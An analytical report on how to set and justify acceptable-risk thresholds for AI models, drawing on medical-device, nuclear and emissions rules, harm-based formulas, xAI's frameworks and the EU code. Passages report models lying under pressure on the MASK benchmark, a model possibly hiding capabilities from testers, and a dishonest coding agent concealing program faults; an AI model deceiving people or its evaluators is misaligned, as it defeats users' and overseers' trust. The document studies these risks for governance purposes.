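| 510(k) | Almost any device legally marketed since before 1976 | Yes | Recalls, but they don't automatically reopen the clearance of later devices |
| GAMAB | A comparable system in service | Yes, but under EU rules the reference must still qualify for approval | Accident investigations |
| US air toxics law | The best-performing 12% of plants | No, the EPA uses measured emissions | A required review of health risk |
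| British driver standard | A careful and competent human driver | No | The government must monitor vehicles in use |

The choice of baseline mattered most for the hip implant. The repeat-surgery rate for all hip replacements was about 3%, less than a quarter of the ASR XL's 13%. If the FDA had required DePuy to match the hips surgeons were using in 2008, the ASR XL would have failed, so a deployed baseline would have protected patients. The actual rule harmed them by letting DePuy choose obsolete products for the comparison and by not requiring it to measure how often patients needed repeat surgery.

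Chaining made that mistake harder to see, because each clearance looked like evidence for the next. Chaining is less dangerous if each new product is measured afresh and the best result so far remains the baseline. The same problem could arise under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows developers to do less testing of models that are "similarly safe" to ones already assessed.

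Checking for harm after release can correct both kinds of error, but only if someone collects the data. Joint registries in Australia and Britain exposed problems with the ASR XL hip implant. Thorough testing before release does not seem to be a substitute for these checks. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* reports that Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with full premarket approval and found that most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews had no significant association with later recalls.

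These checks can also be slow. The EPA took 18 years to correct its 2006 decisions on ethylene oxide, while people kept breathing the gas. An AI developer that releases several models a year would need to measure harm much faster, before a faulty model becomes the baseline for its successors.

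## Can a threshold be worked out from the harm it would allow?

The EPA did not discover that its limits on ethylene oxide were too loose until it re-estimated the cancer risk to people living near the plants. An AI developer can use a similar estimate of harm to set a threshold without relying on the old model's score. It decides how much harm it will tolerate, estimates how often a bad answer leads to harm, and calculates the violation rate at which total harm would exceed that amount.

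### From tolerated harm to a violation rate

Let H be the number of serious harms a year that the company will tolerate from its model's bad answers, and N the number of relevant conversations a year. Let q be the chance that a bad answer leads to a serious harm that would not otherwise have happened. The expected number of harms is N × q × the violation rate, so

highest allowed violation rate = H / (N × q)

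With invented values of H = 10, N = 50 million and q = 1 in 10,000, the limit is 10/5,000, or 0.2%. The successor's rate of 1.9% is below its predecessor's 2% but more than nine times this limit. The successor would lead to about 95 serious harms a year, compared with 100 for the old model. Switching would still prevent five harms a year, so the company might reasonably switch while it works on something better.

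The limit applies to the rate in real use, which can be very different from the rate in a test. If use doubles, the limit halves to 0.1%.

The hardest value to estimate is q. The table shows what happens if its true value is ten times higher or lower than the company's estimate.

| Chance that a bad answer leads to harm (q) | Highest allowed violation rate | Harms a year at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 950 |
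| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 9.5 |

A limit somewhere between 0.02% and 2% can still be useful, because the company doesn't need to know q exactly. The successor meets the limit only if q is below about 1 in 95,000, so the company can ask whether it has good evidence that q is that low, which is easier than estimating q.

The company has to average the harm across all three values of q, not use only the middle one. If the three values are equally likely, their average is about 1 in 2,700, mostly because of the highest value, and the limit falls to 0.054%. Uncertainty about q therefore makes the limit stricter than it would be using the middle value alone. Averaging the three limits instead would give 0.74%, which would allow about 137 expected harms a year.

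### Risk thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI set out the general method in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage.

Most industries that have risk thresholds apply them directly. They estimate the risk of an activity, compare it with the limit, and add safety measures until the estimate is low enough. An AI developer can also use a risk threshold indirectly, to decide where to set a capability threshold. It builds a risk model, which maps the paths from what the AI can do to the harm that might follow. From this it works out the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Afterwards it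 only has to test for the capability, which is easier to measure than the risk. Similarly, a company that has used the formula above to derive a limit of 0.2% for a behaviour can go back to counting violations.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that developers had begun to build risk models but mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences.

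The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm to society directly, while capability is only a proxy for it. They also allow a company to measure different risks in the same unit. Without a common unit, its threshold for biology might allow ten times as many expected deaths as its threshold for hacking without anyone noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder to accept whatever level of risk is later estimated. And because a risk threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers are free to find cheaper or more effective ones.

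Nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers. General-purpose models also have many effects that a developer can't foresee and may not be responsible for, although a regulator could specify which effects count.

A company may also be tempted to adjust its estimate to meet a risk threshold. In the table, changing q from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 turns a clear failure into a narrow pass, and a company could probably find an expert who preferred the lower figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to judge different steps on the path to harm, so that no one can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

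Finally, setting a threshold this way requires someone to make hard value judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly with every release. If q is 1 in 10,000, a company that accepts 1.9% because the old model scored 2% is accepting 95 harms a year, even if it hasn't calculated that number.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For now, they want companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. Crossing a risk threshold could still have fixed consequences, such as further testing or a duty to notify the board or a regulator.

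Koessler and colleagues want limits on added risk to be absolute, such as "at most ten more harms a year", rather than relative, such as "at most 5% more harm than today". They also stress that the right number depends on what it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Similarly, if the company's ten tolerated harms have to cover four equally common and equally dangerous kinds of bad answer, the violation rate for each kind can be at most 0.05%.

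Other industries offer little help in choosing the number because their limits vary so widely. In one survey, limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Modelling an attack step by step

The most detailed published method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk of an attack into four factors:

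expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their method has six steps. The researchers choose a set of representative attacks, break each one into factors, and estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then choose benchmarks to indicate how much a model could help. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to give a range for the total damage.

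An attacker usually has to complete several steps in a row, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI raises every step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. These small gains at each step nearly double the number of successful attacks, and a test of any one skill could miss that.

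*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. This took so long that, for the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible results.

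The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine cases, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Estimated damage fell for espionage by states and for ransomware against large companies, but this may be partly an artefact. The AI estimators often gave narrower ranges than those for the world without AI, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average.

Both humans and the AI estimated the ransomware case, so comparing their estimates shows how uncertain the results are. Their probabilities for individual steps were similar, within 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was much larger than the AI's, in places more than ten times as large. A few very high estimates pulled up the average of the human results, as the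 highest value of q did in the earlier calculation, so that the average lay above the range containing the middle half of the results.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the omissions in their models support this advice. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so their models don't show how much a developer's safeguards would help. The models also leave out any improvement in defences.

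Such numbers look more precise than they are, but they are still useful because they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its makers have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to test. Numbers also let critics find the exact step they disagree with. In a small trial, the SaferAI researchers deliberately falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to an expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the trial involved only one reviewer, and an expert can catch a wrong figure only where somebody knows roughly what the right one is.

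### A limit on access to a hacking model

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) used this approach to look for minimum standards that could apply to every developer. It set its benchmark for unacceptable harm at $1 billion, a figure taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act.

One calculation starts with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year. The next step is to estimate how much a model as skilled as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level, for example by vetting customers and monitoring their use. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

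The result is proportional to the estimate of current damage, which is very uncertain. The table scales the result to both ends of the estimate's 90% confidence interval and to the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

| Damage a year without AI | Added by public access | Allowed share of public access |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (reported to the FBI) | $2.2 billion | 45% |
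| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

The estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion in every row, so even a large error in the starting figure would not change that conclusion. However, the access that vetted customers could safely have varies sixty-fold across the rows. The other inputs, such as the number of extra attacks, are the researchers' assumptions, and an error in those could change either result. The comparison is also rough, because the $1 billion in the laws refers to a single incident and the estimates are yearly totals.

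Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, rather than on these figures. No model completed the attack before 2026, but GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The researchers propose requiring developers to strengthen their safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. They use the harm model to explain why this ability matters, but would keep the rule even if their estimates of harm changed.

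Their rule also has a statistical flaw. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they require the lower confidence limit for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success in any number of attempts puts the limit above zero (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so one lucky attempt would still be enough. Requiring the limit to be above a higher rate, such as 5%, would avoid this, though someone would then have to justify that figure.

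For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number. They could only list what was missing.

### Risk tiers

A developer that can't estimate harm precisely could sort models into broad bands. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes tiers based on expected harm, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". The developer would commit in advance to safeguards for each tier. For instance, an 85% chance of minor harm or a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm or a 5% chance of serious harm might be unacceptable. The developer would classify its model repeatedly, from before the main training run until after release.

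British nuclear regulation has simple thresholds based on the harm they would allow. If a single plant exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, that risk is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual British rule is that the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

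The company with the 1.9% model might likewise allow release below ten expected harms a year, forbid it above 100 and, between those limits, require every reasonable improvement before release. At a q of 1 in 10,000, the old 2% model and the new 1.9% model would both be in the middle tier, so the company's obligations would not change, which is sensible for such a small improvement. But tiers don't remove the uncertainty about q. The three values of q in the first table give 950, 95 and 9.5 harms, which fall into three different tiers.

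Caputo and colleagues accept that for some risks the margin of error is too wide for numerical tiers. A developer would then describe a set of harmful scenarios and assign the top tier to a scenario that happens in full and lower tiers to early signs of it. If even that is impossible, the developer would go back to defining tiers by capabilities. They think numerical tiers suit cybersecurity, because organisations already report many attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate, and harm to fundamental rights may never fit on a numerical scale.

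They also point out that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies. If ten companies each tolerate ten serious harms a year, the public faces 100, even though each company has stayed within its limit.

### Users in distress

OpenAI has published some of the figures needed for this kind of calculation. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users showed signs of distress in a given week, and how much less common unsatisfactory replies to them had become in real use. The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, as reported in the article *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

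| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People a week | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% |

These people showed a sign of distress, and many of them may have received a good reply. OpenAI didn't publish the share of replies in real use that were still inadequate, so outsiders can't calculate how many people received an inadequate reply. The new model failed in 9% of the conversations in OpenAI's hard self-harm test, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong.

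Suppose that before the update, 10% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week received an unsatisfactory reply, or 120,000 people. A 65% improvement would reduce this to 42,000 a week. That would do very well against any relative threshold, but it would still leave about 2.2 million such cases a year. For these to lead to at most ten serious harms a year, q, the chance that a case leads to serious harm, would have to be below about 1 in 218,000. It could easily be higher for people who may be planning suicide.

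Even N is uncertain when the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found all of these but also wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, half of its alerts would be false and the estimate of N would be twice the true value. The violation rate is also uncertain because it depends on judgement. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

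### Weak evidence and rare harms

OpenAI reported how its model replied but not what happened to the people afterwards, and q depends on that. One family has alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Even if a court agreed, a single case would show that such harm is possible, but not how often it follows a bad reply. To learn that, researchers would have to compare people who received bad replies with similar people who received good ones. They can't ethically give people bad replies on purpose, so they would have to rely on records. The people in those records who received bad replies may have been in greater danger to begin with.

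This method also requires a lot of evidence. In the running example, the 1.9% model passes if q is below 1 in 95,000. By the earlier rule for rare failures, the company could show this with 95% confidence by following up about 285,000 bad answers and finding no serious harm. The model gives about 950,000 bad answers a year, so the company would have to trace the consequences of nearly a third of them.

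Developers have no past AI catastrophes to study, so they have to rely on opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Either the risks overlap heavily, the estimates are too high, or the outlook is very bad, and the figures alone don't show which. The estimates also cover AI as a whole, so a developer can't use them to set a limit for its own model without deciding how much of the risk that model adds.

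Expected harm can also be the same for many small harms and one disaster. A 1% yearly chance of an event that harms 1,000 people has an expected harm of ten people a year, the same as ten accidents a year that each harm one person, but few people would regard the two as equally tolerable. Many regulators therefore have one limit for the risk to an individual and another for events that kill many people at once. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of harm above a certain amount. The company could add a second rule of this kind, although it would have even less evidence for that rule than for q.

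### Benefits left out

The formula counts the harm that bad answers cause but leaves out the harm that good answers prevent. The successor gives about 49 million good answers a year. If one in 500,000 of them prevents a serious harm, for instance by persuading someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the model prevents about 98 harms a year and causes 95. Yet its violation rate is more than nine times the limit.

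A company could account for a model's benefits by raising H for more useful models. Koessler and colleagues accept the principle but show how hard it is to apply. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. That measure is harder to use for AI, because much of AI's possible value, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a developer's revenue. Caputo and colleagues also want developers to consider benefits, but they think measurement has to improve before benefits can be usefully compared with risks.

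A threshold based only on harm is too strict for a model whose users would otherwise have something worse, such as no medical advice at all. But counting benefits gives a company another uncertain number to adjust in its own favour.

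## Who should decide what is acceptable, and what reasons must they give?

A company can adjust its own estimates of harm and benefit, so it matters who sets a threshold and whom they have to convince. Publishing a fixed number doesn't solve this problem, as the AI developer xAI showed with two limits in 2025.

### Two limits without reasons

xAI (2025) stated the limits in a *Risk Management Framework* for its Grok models, dated 20 August. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

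MASK tests honesty separately from accuracy. The tester asks the model a neutral question to find out what it takes to be true, then pressures it to lie and compares the answers. A model counts as dishonest if, for example, it answers the neutral question by saying a product is unsafe but denies this when told to act as the manufacturer's spokesman. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times has made a mistake but hasn't lied.

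Because the test puts models under pressure, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that a model lies in half of its ordinary conversations. But xAI didn't explain what the rate does mean, or why the risk becomes unacceptable at that rate. It used MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model, reasoning that a tendency to deceive could raise that risk. That is a good reason to measure dishonesty, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 50% rather than, say, 10%.

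Some of xAI's models scored near the limit or above it. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The model therefore passes with reasoning on and fails with it off, and xAI's rule didn't specify which setting counts. If customers used the two settings equally often and the test rates held in use, the overall rate would be 55%.

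A coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, did worse, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% at release, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. xAI said the result raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But as the post points out, the rule made no exception for particular uses. The explanation is also weak because the model acts through software tools. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, accepts that tool use brings risks of misuse that ordinary conversation doesn't.

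The limit on restricted questions is stricter, but xAI gave no reason for that number either. Suppose a model answers each dangerous request 5% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. Someone who makes *n* attempts then gets at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which passes 50% at the 14th attempt. Another model might always refuse 95% of the questions and always answer the remaining 5%, which could include the most dangerous ones. Both models would be right at the limit, although they call for different safeguards.

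xAI kept both limits when it revised the framework in December 2025. By April 2026 it was testing honesty on a modified version of MASK, which could change what a score of 50% means. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also reports that the model violated the rules in at most 2% of chat tests but in 30% of tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The framework had no limit for AgentHarm.

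In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK, so the framework no longer commits the company to withhold a model that does badly on that test. xAI still measures honesty with a version of MASK. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has a section on "MASK-Rectified", and xAI corrected the MASK results five days after the card first appeared.

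An absolute threshold can thus be as arbitrary as a relative one. A limit of 50% would let the company in the running example replace its model, which misbehaves 2% of the time, with one that misbehaves 40% of the time. A no-regression rule would prevent this.

### What an outside assessment found missing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and xAI scored 16%.

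Researchers at SaferAI praised the clarity of xAI's two limits but found it unclear how either indicates risk. They gave the company 10% for its quantitative thresholds. They wanted it to connect each threshold to a model of how harm might happen, describe its private test of restricted questions, and use more than one measure for each risk.

xAI did describe how bad an outcome would have to be to count as catastrophic: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It focused on requests with a "non-trivial" risk of such an outcome, without defining "non-trivial". OpenAI similarly defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the 12 companies expressed its tolerance for risk as a combination of severity and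 probability.

None of the companies documented how it had decided what risk to tolerate. Their scores for seeking guidance from regulators or the public were almost all zero. xAI's framework describes how people can comment on Grok's replies on the social network X. Stelling and colleagues rightly gave no credit for this, because commenting on a reply doesn't give people a say in how many bad replies are acceptable.

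These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly. They also had to make fine judgements about vague wording. SaferAI had helped write G42's policy, which came third. Stelling and colleagues give a 1% limit on successful jailbreaks as an example of a measurable threshold for safeguards, but that number would need a justification too.

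### What the EU asks developers to justify

European law now calls for developers to give reasons as well as set limits. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to do so. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

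The Act uses a deployed baseline to decide which models these duties apply to. It covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The capability baseline rises as models improve, but the training threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires a developer to define tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they may also consider its tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. At least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this keeps each risk, and the total risk, acceptable.

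The developer also has to leave a safety margin, for example because testers may have failed to bring out everything a model can do or because users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risks are still not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead with the model.

xAI's limit on dishonesty would have met only part of this standard. It was measurable, but it concerned a tendency without any tier for capability, and xAI gave no argument that 50% kept the risk of losing control acceptable.

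The Code doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. They produced a procedure for justifying a level of risk but left each developer to choose the level, so two companies could follow the procedure and accept very different risks.

Outsiders may also see little of the justification. xAI's framework of June 2026 closely follows the Code's vocabulary, referring to acceptance criteria, risk tiers and safety margins, but contains no values for them. Readers can therefore check less than they could with the 2025 version. Officials may have more detail than the public, because companies that sign the Code send their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models.

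### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. Mainly, the developer can skip independent testing before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. Each exemption applies only to the risk for which the comparison holds.

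To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable quick tests of dangerous capability, apart from small increases that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it riskier. A much more capable successor would therefore not qualify, however well it behaved.

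To qualify, a reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report delivered to the AI Office. In both cases, the developer must also have enough information about the model and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The first way resembles the American rule that lets medical devices from before 1976 serve as predicates, although the Code adds the condition about known risks. It is less clear whether a model that used the shorter route can become the reference for the next. The Code requires a full assessment of the reference model, and a developer could argue that it completed one with the permitted exemptions. If the AI Office accepted that argument, small increases in risk could add up over a chain of models without any outside test.

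If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the developer of a later model that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or meet the duties it skipped. The recall of a predicate device does not automatically affect later devices in this way.

Companies' public frameworks contain little about this route. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, has a section for it, but xAI's framework doesn't mention it. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk acceptance and tiers for four kinds of risk, but no heading for similarly safe models. xAI or OpenAI could still use the route in a report to the AI Office.

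xAI also plans a full assessment of its models at least once a year. When it releases an updated model in between, it may carry out a smaller evaluation to see whether more is needed. If a company releases new versions every few months, such small evaluations could decide how most of them are treated, so it matters what it compares them with.

### What American state law leaves open

California's law on advanced AI, SB-53, defines the catastrophic risks that developers have to consider. Under the definition xAI (2025) quotes in its December framework, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed by a model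 without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but it gives no probability. A developer whose model has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to such an incident can't learn from it whether that risk is acceptable, or whether 0.01% would be. The $1 billion figure in New York's RAISE Act likewise concerns the size of the harm.

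In August 2025 xAI concentrated on incidents with more than 100 deaths. In December it replaced this threshold with California's legal definition of catastrophe, which requires fewer victims, but kept its limits of 1 in 2 and 1 in 20. The stricter definition therefore didn't lead to stricter tests, which is what one would expect if xAI hadn't derived the limits from the harm.

SB-53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could make voluntary limits enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to avoid precise limits. It is much easier to show that a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% has broken a 50% limit than to show that a company has failed to keep risks "acceptable". xAI has not said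 that this is why it dropped its numerical limits.

### Safety cases

A developer could instead have to defend its threshold with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims that someone can check.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common safety arguments for advanced AI. An inability argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try. A dishonesty score bears mainly on the alignment argument, but it can also weaken the other two, because a model that deceives its testers may hide what it can do.

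Suppose the company with the 1.9% model wants to defend a limit of 2%, using the earlier figures of 50 million conversations and ten tolerated harms a year. The safety case would need at least the following claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of answers in real use are unacceptable | Replay of real conversations | People will use the new model for different tasks |
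| The grader finds nearly all violations | Human checks of a random sample | The checkers miss lies they can't verify |
| At most 1 in 100,000 bad answers leads to serious harm | Follow-up of people who received bad answers | Many victims never report the harm |
| Ten serious harms a year are tolerable | A decision by people with the authority to make it | Those who are harmed may not be those who benefit |

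A limit of 2%, stated alone, doesn't show any of the four claims behind it. Once the company writes them down, a critic can accept the measured rate and still reject the case because the evidence on harm is too weak. The company also has to notice when the argument no longer holds, for example because use has grown.

xAI's explanation for Grok Code Fast 1 was a fragment of such an argument. Its claim was that dishonesty matters less in a model that people use mainly for coding. A full safety case would have needed evidence of how people used the model and a reason to think that a dishonest coding agent couldn't do serious damage, for instance by concealing a fault in a program. xAI would also have had to make the exception before it knew the score. An exception made afterwards looks like an excuse, even if the reasoning is sound.

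An obvious weakness of the method is that the developer usually writes the case. A company that has already decided to release a model can collect favourable evidence and leave out the rest. An independent reviewer therefore needs access to the model and the power to reject the argument. Current policies fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies refer to safety cases or similar arguments, but none had shown in advance that its thresholds would keep the remaining risk below the level it tolerates. None had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

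A safety case also can't establish the last claim in the table. Better data can show whether a model causes 10 serious harms a year or 100, but somebody still has to decide whether 10 is tolerable.

### What experts think about who should decide

The fullest evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a project of GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. Of the 379 people invited to respond to 98 statements in September and October 2024, 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

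| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

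The participants firmly rejected letting each company set its own thresholds, which is mostly what happens now. They objected less strongly to governments deciding alone. Of the options in the survey, panels of stakeholders had the most support, followed by governments and companies deciding together.

Participants agreed less about what a threshold should look like. They generally wanted thresholds to be justified, but did not agree on what would justify a particular one. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Participants from companies were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (an average of 0.5, compared with 1.33).

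The survey is weak evidence of what the public would want. About 61% of participants who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain or France, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also held an online consultation open to everyone, but only 45 people took part.

Of the groups they were asked about, participants gave the least support to input from the general public, less than AI companies received. They gave the most support to input from academic and research institutions. About a quarter of participants were academics, so this partly reflects academics' confidence in their own profession's advice.

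### Dividing the decision

A company knows its model better than anyone else and can test it before outsiders have access. It also earns money from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Checks inside companies are often too weak to correct for this conflict of interest. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most documented no senior officer responsible for risk. Companies can therefore provide good measurements, but they are poor judges of whether those measurements are good enough.

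Regulators can demand evidence and enforce a decision, and in a democracy they answer indirectly to the people at risk. Schuett and colleagues note that rules for aviation, medical devices and defence software already require safety cases, so official review of such arguments is not new. But regulators often depend on companies for technical knowledge, and companies try to shape the rules. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation of advanced AI in the United States. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it appeared the day after a White House order on AI security, in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI has relevant knowledge and is entitled to make proposals, but legislators need independent advice to judge them.

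A national regulator also answers only to its own voters. If a model causes most of its harm abroad, the victims have no say in the decision, which is an argument for international minimum standards.

Independent experts can check whether a test resembles real use and estimate how often a bad answer leads to harm. They are better placed than the public to choose between rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. But their training gives them no special authority to decide how many people a chatbot may harm for the sake of its benefits to others.

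The people at risk have the strongest claim to a say in what is acceptable. Someone who has lost money because of a chatbot's lie could reasonably ask why the company accepted so many lies. If the company replies that the old model lied slightly more often, it explains why it replaced that model, but not why the remaining lies were acceptable or why this person should have been among those harmed. A better answer would describe what further improvement would have required, what users would have lost if the company had withheld the model, and what protection or compensation the victims received.

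Members of the public can't judge a violation rate without help, but a panel of them could choose between concrete options. For example, the company could release the model with the 1.9% violation rate now, with an estimated 95 serious harms a year, or add a filter that halves the harm but also blocks some useful medical answers. The panel should include people who could be harmed without using the product, since customers already have some influence through what they buy.

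These strengths suggest a division of labour. The company would measure the violation rate and write the safety case, and independent evaluators would check it with their own tests. A public authority would hear from experts and a panel of affected people, then set the tolerated level of harm and publish its reasons. It could also reject the safety case. When experts disagree about the risk, the authority would have to decide how to act, because the choice between releasing a model and waiting for better evidence affects who bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

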